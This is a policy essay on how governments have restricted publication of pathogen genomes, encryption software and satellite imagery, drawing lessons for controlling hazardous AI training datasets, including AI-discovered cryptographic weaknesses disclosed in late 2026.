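Biologists were arguing about dangerous data long before AI developers were. Since 2001 they have had to decide whether to publish the genomes of pathogens, including a flu virus that killed about 50 million people, and experiments that helped bird flu spread between mammals. They published almost all of it. Human genomes are much harder to get, although they are far less likely to help anyone start an epidemic. Archives restrict them to protect the donors, and governments have begun to worry about foreign access.

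### Why pathogen genomes stayed public

In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Officials then questioned whether anyone should still be able to download the genomes of dangerous microbes. An expert committee considered the question in the National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) and recommended no new restrictions.

The committee expected open data to help defence more than attack. Nobody can predict which scientists will benefit from which data, and in an outbreak like SARS in 2003, researchers everywhere need results quickly. The committee also doubted that restrictions would work. A microbe's genome takes only a few megabytes, many laboratories already had copies, and an attacker denied access to an American database could use a foreign one.

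Many people at the committee's workshop at first liked a compromise in which anyone could get the data by registering a name, address and institution. The committee rejected it because a determined attacker would get round the register, and drug companies feared that rivals could use it to find out what they were working on. The register would also miss many searches, because large research centres download whole databases and search them privately.

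Finally, the committee argued that a sequence alone is little help to an attacker, because working out which genetic change would make a microbe more harmful takes great skill, and an attacker could use a natural strain without knowing its genome. The committee conceded that data on deliberately altered microbes might be more dangerous. It wanted reviewers to consider experiments that alter microbes before the work began, and thought that the data should accompany any published paper.

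The argument about copies is convincing for genomes that are already public, but it doesn't apply to data that only one laboratory has. There was already some reason to doubt the argument about skill. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, recounts that in 2002 American scientists reported making live poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. A skilled laboratory that has a virus's sequence might therefore not need a sample of the virus.

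### The 1918 flu

The flu virus of 1918 and 1919 no longer existed in nature, so an attacker could not have collected it there. By 2005, scientists funded by the US government had sequenced its genome and reconstructed the virus to learn why it was so deadly. The government asked the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. The board unanimously recommended full publication, according to NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing*. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) note in *Restricted Science* that the board decided quickly and with little public debate.

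*The Fear of the Known*, in American Scientist, describes how late objections from government agencies and the health secretary nearly stopped the publication of two papers on the 1918 flu virus. *Nature* published the sequence on October 6, 2005, and *Science* published a study of the virus's effects on mice the next day. The editor of *Science* said the work could help prevent another pandemic. An opinion article in the New York Times called the genome essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

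No misuse of the sequence has come to light in the 21 years since it was published. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because very few people have both the skill to rebuild a virus and the wish to release it. Even if publication had doubled a very small risk, the most likely result would still have been 21 years without misuse.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam planned to publish in *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin planned to publish in *Nature*.

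The advisory board had no legal power over the papers. In December 2011 its members unanimously advised that the journals report the general result but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. They called this advice unprecedented for the life sciences in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Meanwhile, the government began planning a secure system to give scientists with a legitimate need access to the full details.

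The system proved impractical, partly because of export law. Both teams had reluctantly agreed to limited distribution. According to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), they therefore lost the exemption for openly shared research, and American and Dutch export controls applied to their papers. When the board met again in March 2012, foreign experts needed special licences from both governments to read the new versions and had to hand back their paper copies.

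NSABB had to choose between full publication and none. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also feared that other countries would stop sharing flu data if the United States appeared to be hiding some. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus was probably as lethal as the natural one and that his paper would directly help someone trying to misuse it. They also doubted the benefit,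 because existing surveillance was too poor to catch a new pandemic strain before it spread.

Export law was only one reason for the reversal. The authors had also clarified their findings, and a World Health Organization meeting in February had favoured full publication. But GBH describes the lack of a sharing system as a big reason, and board members on both sides said one was badly needed.

### An export licence for a manuscript

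Fouchier still couldn't submit his revised paper. The European Union's dual-use list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses, and the Dutch government held that sending detailed information about such a virus outside the Union required a licence. Slides on the website of UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, describe a licence as the only instrument that seemed available. Sending the information without one could bring up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. The government had to act before Fouchier submitted the paper because *Science* is an American journal and, as he told reporters, would then have had a constitutional right to print it.

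In March, a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, listed four options: publish everything for everyone, publish everything for a limited group, publish only part, or publish nothing. Officials then held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts in The Hague. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it on April 27. The state secretary responsible, Bleker (2012), told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* that he had taken into account the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. Kawaoka's paper was about to appear anyway, so a refusal would have protected only the details specific to Fouchier's.

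Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether it had needed a licence. Its lawyer argued that the methods were already in the public domain and that the work was basic scientific research. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments, reasoning that exemptions from a rule against the spread of weapons should be narrow. The court found that the team had gone beyond known methods by identifying which genetic changes mattered. It also said that creating an airborne virus was a practical goal and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would now need permits.

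An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015, but it did not decide whether export law covered the paper. Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, so he had suffered no damage for a court to remedy. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, concludes that the lower court should never have taken the case.

Under the Haarlem reasoning, neither exemption would clearly have covered new measurements of a listed virus taken to train a prediction model. New measurements are not in the public domain, and a dataset made for a prediction tool has a practical purpose. The ruling was annulled, however, so it sets no precedent for other courts.

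Enemark objects that the regulation let officials choose only between censorship and full publication, and proposes a permit for sending complete findings to named scientists. The government would then tell every country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention who had received the findings. The licences for the board's March meeting suggest that governments can approve named readers, at least in small numbers. A larger system would need someone to decide which laboratories in which countries deserved access, and authors would get less credit than for an ordinary publication. The system would also do nothing about misuse inside the European Union.

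### Review before the experiment

American officials already wanted to catch such problems before anyone had written a paper. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a March 2012 policy that required extra scrutiny of federally funded projects if they involved one of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and could be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to spread. The policy would have covered the bird flu experiments if it had been in place earlier.

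In 2013, the health department added stricter conditions for funding some bird flu research. Among other things, the altered virus had to be one that could also arise naturally, and the researchers had to expect to share their results widely, so work whose results would have to stay secret didn't qualify. In 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and coronaviruses, and in 2017 it adopted a broader system of review.

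A May 2024 policy combined these rules. It required high-level review of the riskiest pathogen research and a judgment that the benefits justified the danger of a pandemic. Like the earlier policies, it covered only government-funded work. It encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

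The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), forbids federal funding for experiments that are likely enough to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent easier to spread or harder to treat. Another is bringing back an extinct agent, so a proposal to reconstruct the 1918 virus would probably be denied federal funding today. Work that only might have such an outcome needs review by an independent body. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have set up the review system and issued their guidance, which the policy requires by mid-November. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own committees.

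The policy allows purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. For example, a university may use a federal grant to train a model that predicts which variants of a virus spread best. If the team then proposes to make one of those variants in the laboratory, the experiment needs review and may be ineligible for funding. The team can't use federal money to do the computing with a laboratory in a listed country, even if nobody handles a virus. A White House group will monitor AI in biology, an approach that Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with an outright funding ban.

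The policy has no separate rule for datasets, but a funding agency can require a team to limit how it shares information. Institutions must also avoid releasing anything that compromises national security, though the policy sets no test for what does. The largest effect is on whether the data is produced at all, because the measurements most useful for training a model on how viruses spread come from experiments that now need review or cannot get federal money.

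Private companies are mostly free of these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on the safety and security of biological laboratories. The new policy also leaves the export regulations unchanged, so a team that agrees not to publish a dataset openly could still lose the research exemption, as the bird flu researchers did, and then need licences to share the data with trusted foreign colleagues.

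### Human genomes

Archives of human genomes began restricting access to protect the people whose genomes they hold. A genome can reveal a person's risk of disease and who their relatives are, and the person can't replace it after a leak. The NIH's dbGaP archive holds genetic and health data from many studies. Anyone can see which studies it contains, but to get individual records, a researcher has to describe a project to a committee, and the researcher's institution has to promise to protect the data and not to identify anyone.

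The NIH has both tightened and loosened public access to genomic data. In 2008 American geneticists showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could tell from a study's summary statistics whether that person had taken part. The NIH then removed such statistics from public view. It restored public access to most of them in 2018, after deciding that the risk was low and the scientific value high. An archive that starts with restrictions can relax them later, but the NIH could not recall the statistics that people had downloaded before 2008.

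In April 2025 the NIH closed its controlled archives to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A Justice Department rule on transfers of bulk personal data took effect a few days later. Access used to depend on who wanted the data and for what project. It now also depends on where that person works, so a cancer researcher in Shanghai is ineligible even with a perfect record on privacy.

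China has treated its citizens' genomes as a national resource for longer. Regulations that took effect in July 2019 cover biological samples and the genetic data derived from them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store these resources in China, and can use them for research only with a Chinese partner. The Chinese side must notify the authorities and file a copy of the data before giving it to a foreign organisation. In 2015, under earlier rules, the science ministry halted a study with the University of Oxford after finding that part of the Chinese sequencing group BGI had sent genetic information abroad without permission.

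More detailed Chinese rules followed in July 2023. They require a security review for some transfers, including those with genome sequences from more than 500 people, but they don't cover clinical records, medical scans or protein data. The threshold is easy to apply because each genome belongs to one person and officials can count people, but most training data has no such natural unit.

### When the reader is a model

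None of the pathogen cases tested a lasting restriction. Officials delayed the two bird flu papers for some months before both came out. The human genome archives have kept many records from the public for nearly twenty years, but those records started out private, and nobody could get the same person's genome from a public database. New pathogen measurements could also start out private if their funders decide on access before anyone publishes them.

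More than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to treat some pathogen data like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Health records are a useful model for applications and agreements, but stolen records mostly hurt the people in them, while a hazardous dataset could endanger people who have nothing to do with it. Applicants are also harder to judge. A committee can check that a project is sound and an institution's computers are secure, but a scientist who intends harm may still submit a good proposal.

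AI weakens one of the main arguments for open genomes. The 2004 committee thought that sequences become dangerous only when the user has "a sophisticated ability to exploit them" and intends harm. A biological model such as Evo 2 can supply part of that ability. The committee wanted experts to keep reviewing advances in case they justified new limits on access, so someone could accept its reasoning and still reach a different conclusion today. Its other points hold up better, because an attacker still needs to do difficult laboratory work and the same open data can train models that help design vaccines.

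Reviewers would also have to assess data differently. In 2011 the advisory board proposed removing the details that would let a person repeat one experiment. A model learns from patterns across many results, so training one doesn't require repeating any experiment. If a journal removed the methods but printed thousands of measurements, it would hinder a person in the laboratory much more than someone training a model. A thousand papers could also each pass review and together form a training set that nobody had reviewed as a whole.

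Someone with approved access could also train a model and share its weights. In 2025, the NIH told researchers not to share generative models trained on controlled human data, because a model can reveal its training data. An archive of hazardous pathogen data would need a similar condition even more, because a model trained on it could make dangerous predictions without reproducing any of the records.

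## What does cryptography show about restricting publication?

Thirty years before the biosecurity board considered the bird flu papers, American cryptographers agreed to let an intelligence agency read their manuscripts before publication. The government also required licenses to export encryption software, as it did for weapons, until software authors went to court over their right to publish code. In late 2026 the argument over publication resumed because AI models had started finding weaknesses in encryption.

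### A review that authors could ignore

Until the 1970s, most serious American research on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then academics began to publish, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that others were tapping. The NSA had reason to worry, because a foreign government that adopted such methods would be harder to spy on.

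*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) begins its account with a 1977 symposium of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, where researchers planned to present several important cryptography papers. An NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE that the talks might violate the arms regulations. The symposium went ahead, but a university lawyer advised Hellman to present his students' work himself, and he did. The following year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get approval before publishing their own cryptographic ideas.

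The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that it sought to fund work in computational mathematics that researchers had proposed to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The dispute reached the front page of the New York Times in August 1980. That December, the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) devoted a chapter of a report to public cryptography. The report also covered secret patents and atomic data.

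By then the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had convened the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its members included academics and the NSA's top lawyer. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) presented the group's proposal to computer scientists. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA, which would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three chosen by the president's science adviser from names supplied by the head of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only give advice, so the author would still be free to publish.

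One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had briefly put one of his inventions under a secrecy order in 1978, and he thought even voluntary restraints would damage the field.

By the later 1980s researchers had submitted perhaps a couple of hundred papers under the scheme, and the NSA had objected to only a handful. Nobody formally abolished the scheme, but it fell out of use. Researchers in Israel and Europe had little reason to send their work to an American intelligence agency, and many younger Americans never started doing so. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers, and the NSA reportedly asked the company not to publish it. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

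Another weakness of the scheme was that explaining an objection could reveal the danger, but an author given no explanation had to take the objection on trust. Any review of hazardous datasets would have the same problem. The NSA was asking authors to trust it while it was in open conflict with academics. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists other causes of friction, including review clauses in university grants and limits on cryptographers' contact with foreign visitors.

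### Software as a munition

Export licensing, unlike the review, was compulsory. Encryption software was on the US Munitions List, so a company needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. From 1992, officials approved mass-market products quickly if they used short keys, typically 40 bits.

In the 1990s, American browsers came in two editions, one with 128-bit keys for domestic use and one with 40-bit keys for almost everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

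President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000 the department went further and let companies export products of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. Foreign alternatives were already available. In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

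The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers the encryption rules a cautionary tale because they made foreigners less secure and hurt American companies "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". That may be too harsh. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which would have helped the NSA, but the agency's gains are secret, so outsiders can't weigh them against the harm.

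The 2000 reform also let people publish encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, without a licence. They only had to email the government a copy or a link. Since 2021 this duty has applied only to "non-standard" cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Authors don't have to wait for officials to approve the code. With a similar rule for datasets, officials would know what was circulating and researchers would have little extra work, but the rule would not help if a dataset was too dangerous to publish at all.

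### The weak keys that stayed

Web servers in the 1990s had to support export-grade encryption so that foreign browsers could connect. When the restrictions ended, many developers left the old option in their software. This seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer used that option.

In March 2015 a team led by researchers at the French institute Inria and Microsoft announced the FREAK attack, in which someone able to tamper with a connection could trick many browsers and servers into using a 512-bit export key. (These keys belong to a different type of system, so their length isn't comparable with the 40 bits above.) Breaking one took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. The NSA's public website was vulnerable, and scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export keys.

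The Logjam attack followed in May. It used export-grade versions of Diffie and Hellman's method, which 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites still supported. Most of the vulnerable servers shared one large prime number. After a week of preparation for that prime, researchers could break a connection in about a minute, which put 7 percent of the top million sites at risk.

These figures measure exposure, and nobody knows how often spies or criminals used either weakness. But the exposed users included Americans, whom the controls were never meant to affect, and the risk lasted 15 years after the policy ended.

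A ban on selling a dataset would not by itself put a flaw in anyone's software, so the comparison with cryptography fits better if companies respond to a ban by selling reduced editions abroad. If a company removed examples of software flaws from a training set before exporting it, foreign coding models trained on that set might miss flaws in programs that Americans also run.

### Is source code speech?

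The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, especially its power to require permission before someone speaks. Three men used it to challenge the encryption controls.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back. Officials said yes, but when he asked about a disk with the same code, they said it needed a licence. A federal trial judge in Washington upheld the licence requirement in 1996. The judge assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, and accepted that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do in a computer rather than because of the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over the export rules, and the case ended without a higher court ruling on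 the restriction.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. He challenged the licensing rules and won, first before a trial judge in California and then, in May 1999, before the Ninth Circuit appeals court by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The decision is no longer a precedent, although people still cite it as proof that code is speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003 after officials said they didn't intend to enforce the remaining rules against him.

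Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The ruling still binds federal courts in four states. But the judges also said the government has more room to restrict code than ordinary writing, because computers can run code. They struck nothing down and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new export rules.

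In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The surviving decisions therefore give code some protection, but none of the three cases left in force an appeals court ruling that an encryption export control was unconstitutional.

### Is a dataset speech?

Source code got its protection partly because people read it to learn how something works. That reason is weaker for a dataset of ten million captioned photographs or a trillion words of web text, which nobody reads from beginning to end. But a dataset doesn't do anything until someone trains a model on it, so the argument that code is partly a machine also applies less directly to data.

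The Supreme Court came close to deciding whether data is speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred the sale and use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses such as research. A lower court, considering a similar law in New Hampshire, had compared such records to beef jerky, a mere commodity. The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" and saw a strong argument that the records were speech too. He didn't need to settle that, because the law was invalid either way for singling out marketing and the companies that did it.

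Legal scholars disagree about how far this reaches. Jane Bambauer, in *Is Data Speech?* (2014), argues that for practical purposes data should count as speech whenever a rule restricts it in order to stop people from learning something. Neil Richards, in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015), reads *Sorrell* as a narrow ruling against a badly drafted law and thinks governments can still regulate most trade in data. Both were writing mainly about privacy, but a control on hazardous datasets would fit Bambauer's description closely, since its purpose is to keep people from learning something.

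The answer probably depends on the dataset and on what its owner wants to do with it. A table showing how each mutation changes a virus is a scientific finding, and a ban on publishing it would be hard to distinguish from a ban on publishing a paper. The simulated offices that laboratories buy for their models are software, so the Sixth Circuit's reasoning applies, including the extra room it leaves for regulation. A rule that singles out data by subject, such as "measurements of how viruses spread", is also easier to challenge, because courts are suspicious of rules that depend on what the speech is about.

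A private sale is easier to restrict than a public posting. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the government could control technical know-how that a company supplied to a foreign firm, but only if the know-how related directly to an item on the Munitions List and the company knew or had reason to know of its intended use. A licence requirement for selling a training environment to a foreign laboratory would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on posting the same files online, although Congress has separately limited some controls on "informational materials".

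The government has more legal freedom to restrict publication through conditions on research grants than through bans backed by prison. This helps explain why the American rules on dangerous biology research work through funding.

### A control that caught the defenders

Supporters of the 2013 Wassenaar control on software for breaking into computers wanted to stop European companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But the drafters had to describe the spyware in technical terms, and security researchers use much of the same technology.

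The states defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections in order to take data or change how a program runs. They controlled the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Controlling the software itself would have criminalized people whose laptops were infected with it.

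In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed an American version. Researchers objected that proving to a software maker that a flaw is real often requires writing a small program that exploits it. Under the proposal, explaining such a program to a foreign colleague could require a licence. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its own security staff work in several countries. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that autumn because of the legal uncertainty.

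The control also depended on the judgment of whoever issued the licences. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries, then withdrew it in 2016 after leaked files exposed the company's customers.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology control, so no licence is needed to share details of a flaw with whoever is responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. The United States adopted its version in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

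A rule for benchmarks could copy this exemption fairly directly. A tester who finds that a model answers dangerous virology questions needs to send the questions and answers to the model's developer, who may be abroad. The rule could allow that transfer and still require a licence to sell the same material to anyone else. The exemption would work less well for openly available models, because thousands of people may modify them and no single person is responsible for fixing them.

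### What Anthropic published in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. Lattices are the basis for much of the encryption that governments want people to use once quantum computers can break today's systems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on the difficulty of finding a grid point close to a given position. Some systems use grids with a repeating structure, which makes encryption more efficient but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

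One paper describes a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the attack's running time as roughly *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured part. This means that as *n* grows, the encryption gets stronger much more slowly than experts had believed. But the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and add more parts for extra security. Against their smallest versions, the attack would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical.

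The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support. It expected someone to improve the attack soon.

Several panel members received the results on November 16, two weeks before publication. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts with the US government at the same time. The panel has 21 members from universities and industry in several countries, including Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger, two of the researchers behind Logjam. CIRG describes its role as advising on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. The members serve in a personal capacity, so neither Anthropic nor a government can make them approve anything.

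Information leaked from the review circle before the papers were published. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview, reports that publication slipped from November 25 to 27 and then to 30 while rumours spread that someone had broken the internet's encryption. Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, blamed the leak on a circle that was too large and used ordinary workplace chat. By his account, Anthropic had distributed about 26 results. One paper can contain several results, so this figure doesn't mean that Anthropic withheld most of them.

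Anthropic published the attack itself in full. The decision was fairly easy because nobody could use the attack against a real system, and outsiders could help find out whether it might become practical. Anthropic had handled an earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, in much the same way. It told HAWK's designers in June and disclosed the attack on a public mailing list when it released its paper.

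### What the companies kept back

A more dangerous discovery stayed secret. On December 2, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption. Eight technology companies backed that call the same day, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

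Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's technology chief called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

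As in the 1981 scheme, researchers went to the government voluntarily before publishing. This arrangement is more likely to work in the short term, because the results are held by two companies rather than a scattered profession, and both have an interest in keeping them from attackers. But outsiders can't check the decision. The lattice papers came with an assessment by named cryptographers, while for the other weaknesses the public must rely on what two companies and two governments say. The panel had just urged AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

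Secrecy may not last long either. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. If so, a comparable laboratory needed only about a month. The companies warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't show that anyone should publish the methods.

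Google tried a compromise in March 2026, when it had a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography. It withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning how it works, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026). The proof gave defenders a credible warning, but EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that outsiders soon rediscovered the hidden improvement. This is unsurprising, since they knew that a solution existed and how good it was. An owner who withholds a hazardous dataset but announces what a model learned from it takes a similar risk, though a rival would still have to collect the data.

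Even a short period of secrecy is useful in cryptography, because defenders can use the time to replace weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. But many other organisations will take years longer, and spies can store encrypted messages now to read later. Defenders have no comparable replacement when measurements show how to make a virus spread more easily, so a few months' delay would achieve much less unless they used the time to develop a vaccine or treatment.

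## What does satellite imagery show about restricting data?

Satellite imagery is a closer comparison for datasets than encryption is, because satellite companies sell observations, while encryption controls restricted methods and programs. Governments have restricted the satellite imagery business since the 1990s. Officials mostly worry about recent images, which can show an enemy where ships and aircraft are today. A training set can be useful even if its images are all ten years old, so some of the tools that work for satellite imagery would do little for datasets.

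### Closing the shutter

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, an American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold pictures of an area for reasons of national security, a power called "shutter control". Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that such an order is largely shielded from a First Amendment challenge because it goes to a satellite operator rather than a news publisher. Someone who collects photographs from the web needs no licence, so the government has no similar condition to invoke.

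The government has never formally used shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country in high resolution. Instead of invoking shutter control, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of the area for about $1.9 million a month. The purchase required no court ruling and the company lost no income, but journalists and aid groups couldn't buy the pictures.

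A government could do the same with a hazardous dataset that only one laboratory owns, such as new measurements of how a virus spreads. This would be legally simpler than a ban, but a laboratory that expects payment for its silence has more reason to produce such data. The method also depends on there being only one seller, and satellite imagery now has several. Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than 200 satellites, and it has competitors in Europe and Asia.

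### Limits that follow the competition

In 1996, Congress restricted satellite images of Israel but tried to take foreign competitors into account. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment let American companies sell images of the country only if they were no more detailed than those already commercially available. NOAA set the limit at two metres, the width of ground covered by each pixel, and applied it to Gaza and the West Bank as well.

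Half-metre French satellite images of the same places were on sale from about 2012. Under the amendment, the American limit should have changed soon afterwards, but NOAA kept it at two metres until July 2020, when it moved to 0.4 metres. A car covers about two pixels at the old limit and about 50 at the new one. For those eight years, the rule mainly disadvantaged American sellers and the people who relied on their images, including archaeologists who campaigned for the change. A limit tied to foreign availability works only if officials keep checking what is available, and in this case they had little reason to do so quickly.

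NOAA's 2020 licensing rule sets a satellite's restrictions according to whether others can offer the same images. If sources outside the American licensing system already offer substantially the same images, the satellite gets the lightest conditions and is exempt from shutter control, the government's power to order a halt. If only other American licensees offer them, the government can order a halt. A satellite whose images nobody else can match may face special conditions, but these expire after a year unless officials extend them, normally to no more than three years in total. NOAA removed 39 of these conditions in 2023. Any halt must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", as Columbia Journalism Review notes.

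Expiry dates require officials who want to keep a restriction to argue for it again. They would be easy to add to restrictions on datasets. Comparing datasets with those of competitors would be harder, because officials can read a satellite's resolution and the frequency of its passes from a specification but have no similar measure for a dataset.

### Germany's check on each request

Germany's 2007 satellite data security law regulates individual orders for images. Parliament passed it shortly before images from TerraSAR-X, a German radar satellite, went on sale. The law covers German satellites whose performance exceeds set thresholds.

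The seller first runs each request through a formula set by government regulation. The formula takes account of how much the image reveals, what area it shows, how soon after collection the customer would receive it, who the customer is and where the data would go. If the formula does not mark the request as sensitive, the seller delivers the image without contacting the government. Otherwise, the seller needs a permit from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, where officials judge whether delivery could harm Germany's security, its foreign relations or peace between nations.

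A ministry of agriculture should have no trouble ordering a month-old picture of wheat fields, but a new customer who wants this morning's picture of an air base within the hour will probably have to wait for an official. The advantage of this system is that ordinary customers barely notice it, and officials can spend their time on the few orders that deserve attention.

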